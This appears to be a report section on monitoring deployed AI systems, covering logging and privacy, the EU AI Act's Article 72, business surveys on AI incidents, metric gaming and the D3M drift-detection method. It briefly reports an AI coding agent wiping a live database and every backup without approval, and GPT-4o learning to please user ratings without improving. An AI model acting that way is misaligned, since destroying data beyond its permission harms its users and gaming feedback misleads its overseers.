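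Privacy makes it difficult to keep records for monitoring. Customers tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and home addresses, and EU data protection law requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. However, people who take part in a real-world test of a high-risk system outside the official test environments can withdraw and demand that the developer permanently delete their personal data. Those who had a bad experience may be the most likely to do so, which would make the remaining records too favourable.

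The shop in the earlier example can limit the conflict by keeping less information as time passes. It had received 60% of its complaints by the end of the month after the answer. If it deleted the text of its conversations then, it could not trace the other 40%. It could instead keep the full text for five months and then only the identifier, date, versions, subject and outcome. Staff would keep any conversation that led to a complaint until they had resolved the complaint. They should also keep a small random sample of other conversations, because complaints alone can't show how often the same answer caused no trouble.

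Even the short record can identify somebody if it includes an order number, so the shop should store the link between identifiers and customers separately and limit who can use it.

### What developers and deployers can each see

Someone other than the investigator holds much of the information needed to explain a failure. A developer usually has the logs but doesn't know the consequences, while a deployer often knows the consequences but doesn't have the logs.

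| Information | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Usually, unless the contract or privacy settings prevent it | Only if it keeps its own logs |
| Changes to the model or servers | Yes | Only what the developer announces |
| Edits before the output was used | No | Yes, if it saves both the draft and the final text |
| Complaint, refund or reversal | Rarely | Usually |
| Harm to people outside the deployer | Rarely | Sometimes |

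Microsoft might have had a log of the search that produced the invented football match, but it could not have learned from the log that the answer would appear in a police report. West Midlands Police had the report and saw its consequences, but took 80 days to name Copilot as the source. During the Claude server faults, a deployer that had changed nothing might have seen complaints rise and wasted days looking for a fault in its own software.

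Developers and deployers can fix much of this in their contract. The developer would provide a request identifier with every answer and announce changes that could affect quality. The deployer would report confirmed failures, with the identifier and severity of each, and the total number of requests it made in the same period. It would not have to send names or whole conversations unless the developer needed them to find the cause.

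The arrangement depends on trust, because a deployer may worry that the developer will train on its customers' conversations, and a developer may worry that a deployer will use failure data to demand a discount. If the model is open-weight and the deployer runs it on its own servers, the developer has no logs, so the deployer has to keep all the records.

### What a developer should count

When developers calculate failure rates, they should count only requests from deployers that report failures. Suppose a model handles a million requests a month, but the hospitals that report failures account for only 200,000 of them. If those hospitals confirm 40 failures, the recorded rate is 40 in 200,000. Dividing by the full million would make the rate look one-fifth as high.

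Developers should count reports separately for each model version and compare versions over the same length of time after release, because complaints about the newest one are still arriving. They also shouldn't assume that the deployer with the most reports has the worst system. That deployer may check more carefully, and it will soon stop sending reports if the developer treats them as evidence of incompetence.

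The people an AI system harms may not be its users. Dai and colleagues suggest that a reporting scheme could also accept reports from users' friends and families, and from patients whose doctors use an AI tool. In one of their hypothetical reports, someone says a chatbot has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. A thumbs-down button can't collect such a report, because the person writing it has no account and no transcript. A form for non-users would have to accept a description of what happened, with approximate dates.

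The developer can investigate the report without telling the sender anything about the partner's conversations. Sharing them would let a jealous spouse use the form for spying. The developer would also need to guard against malicious reports, perhaps by checking a sample against the logs before drawing conclusions from the total. Dai and colleagues mention paying for reports that prove correct, and publishing summaries so that people know which problems others have raised. Either could bring in more reports, so the developer should record when it introduces each one to avoid mistaking the increase for a rise in failures.

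After each confirmed failure, the developer should search its old logs for the same problem. Anthropic's search after the OpenAI breach found incidents that nobody outside had reported, but missed another incident. A developer can estimate how much a search misses by adding invented examples of the problem to a copy of the logs. If the search finds 45 of 50, it misses about 10% of examples like those, though real failures may be harder to recognise.

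Finally, developers should publish how often known problems occur. OpenAI has done this for conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Such figures are most useful if the developer also explains which conversations it left out, which model versions the figures cover and how often its classifier is wrong. Mengesha and colleagues had to apply OpenAI's figures to other chatbots because they had no comparable data from Google.

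Some developers also examine conversations that nobody reported. Dai and colleagues describe Clio, an Anthropic system that groups similar conversations and has Claude label each group, so that staff can discover unexpected uses. Clio can cover far more conversations than a complaint log, but it does not record what users did with the answers.

### Article 72 of the EU's AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" relevant performance data throughout a system's lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the developer must use it to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the developer must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

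Article 72 doesn't require developers to estimate failure rates, conduct random audits or publish their results. A developer could probably comply by collecting complaints without estimating how many failures go unreported. Developers also don't have to collect sensitive operational data from police forces and other law enforcement bodies, so they may learn least about failures in policing.

Every developer of a high-risk system needs a written monitoring plan. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by 2 February 2026. The Commission later proposed dropping the common format to give companies more flexibility, according to a Council of the EU summary. Under the amended Act, the Commission must instead issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost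 of a Commission text, describes the template as voluntary. If each developer chooses its own definitions in the meantime, regulators will find it hard to compare their results.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for monitoring AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The requirements that monitoring is supposed to check don't apply to those products until August 2028, so for two years a developer could have a duty to monitor compliance with rules that are not yet in force.

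### What companies do now

Surveys suggest that many organisations have no formal procedure for handling AI failures. BSI, Britain's national standards body, found in its October 2026 survey that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) repeats that figure and adds that only 38% had an AI governance programme. The results apparently come from a poll of 1,287 business leaders in nine markets. Mills (2026) reports in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* that 47% had a formal process for managing AI incidents, so at least 28% must have had a failure and no such process.

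The 75% is the share of companies that reported at least one failure in the year, not the share of AI uses that failed. If only one use in 10,000 failed, a company that used AI about 14,000 times in the year, or 53 times per working day, would have a 75% chance of at least one failure. Some of the other 25% may have had failures that nobody noticed. Better monitoring could therefore increase the figure in next year's survey even if AI systems improved.

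Incident handling seems to be spreading. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis* reports that in 2025, 29% of businesses had a process for managing AI incidents and 32% had one for logging problems or inaccuracies. The rise from 29% to 47% may be partly due to differences between the two polls. A separate July report, BSI (2026), found that only 35% of organisations formally assessed the performance of their AI systems. A company can have a procedure for responding to incidents without checking whether its system is causing any.

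A larger survey for IBM looked at how companies respond to known AI incidents. It covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). Four in five said that an AI incident had reached the board or senior leadership in the past year, and 40% of those organisations had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. For the other 60%, repairing the software may have been enough.

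All these figures rely on executives' memories, which are weak evidence. Both sponsors also have a commercial interest in AI governance, since BSI certifies companies' AI management systems and IBM sells governance software. Executives may also know little about the tools their staff use. More than two in five of the leaders BSI polled admitted using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. A company probably has no logs from such a tool, so it would struggle to trace a failure even if a customer complained.

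### Harm that happens before anyone reports it

This kind of monitoring improves a system only after someone has been harmed, which is a valid objection when failures are sudden and severe. Mills describes a case from April 2026 in which an AI coding agent wiped a company's live database and every backup in nine seconds. The agent did not need anyone's approval, and no complaint could have arrived in time to stop it. The company needed tighter limits on what the agent could access, and backups the agent could not reach.

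Most failures in customer service repeat, so learning from the early victims can protect later ones. If a system quotes the wrong price to 100 customers a month, finding the fault after two months instead of eight spares 600 customers. Staff corrections can reveal a fault even earlier, because an employee may catch the wrong price before the customer pays it. Deployers still have to test the system before release. A hospital, for example, should not use patients' injuries to find errors that an ordinary test would have caught.

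### Targets and gaming

A signal becomes less reliable once someone's bonus depends on it. A manager can reduce complaints by hiding the complaint form, refunds by demanding more proof, and reversals by making appeals harder, all without making the assistant more accurate.

The random audit offers some protection because it doesn't depend on complaints, but people can game it too. A team that grades its own assistant's conversations may be lenient with doubtful answers. Another department should therefore draw the sample, and a second reviewer should regrade some conversations without seeing the first grades. Staff also have less reason to hide failures when they're rewarded for finding and fixing them than when their target is zero complaints.

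A model can also learn to do well on a signal without improving, as GPT-4o did when OpenAI trained it partly on users' ratings. A developer should keep some audited conversations out of training and use them only for evaluation.

### Automated grading and label-free monitoring

AI models can now grade every live output. This is worth doing because it is fast, can cover conversations that users did not complain about, and can direct reviewers to the most likely failures. But it does not replace complaints or paying people to read 500 conversations. A grader may make the same mistakes as the model it grades, and its rules may leave out what matters, as they did for the Singapore coffee-ordering agent. Deployers can find these gaps only by comparing the grades with a random audit and with what happened to customers.

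Some methods try to detect a decline in performance without knowing any correct answers, which would be useful when outcomes take weeks or years to appear. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues describe one such method, D3M, in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*. It compares a model with many slightly different versions of itself that also fit the training data. These versions mostly agree on familiar cases. If they disagree more than usual on new cases, the model's answers have probably become less reliable.

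Before release, the developer draws many samples from data the model was not trained on. For each sample, it finds the version of the model that disagrees with the original most often, and records how often they disagree. After release, it repeats this with each batch of new cases and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 95% of the earlier samples. With that threshold, the chance of a false alarm is about 5% per batch if nothing has changed.

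Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a model that uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. The patient data had drifted since 2017, but the model's accuracy had barely fallen. D3M correctly raised no alarm, while methods that only measure changes in the data raised many. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients over 85. The model got worse, and D3M detected the decline more often as the share of older patients grew.

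D3M's performance on three standard datasets was mixed. With batches of 50 cases, it detected the decline in 69% of tests on heart disease data, 74% on photographs of objects and 99% on images of tissue samples. A competing method detected the decline in 98% of tests on the heart disease data.

D3M is designed to detect declines in performance caused by a change in the inputs, such as a shift towards older patients. If the shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14 but forgot to update the assistant, customers would ask the same questions as before, and every version of the model would still give the same answer, 30 days. D3M would raise no alarm, but customers whose returns were refused would soon complain. D3M also doesn't yet work for models that people use by writing prompts, which include most current chatbots and the shop's assistant.
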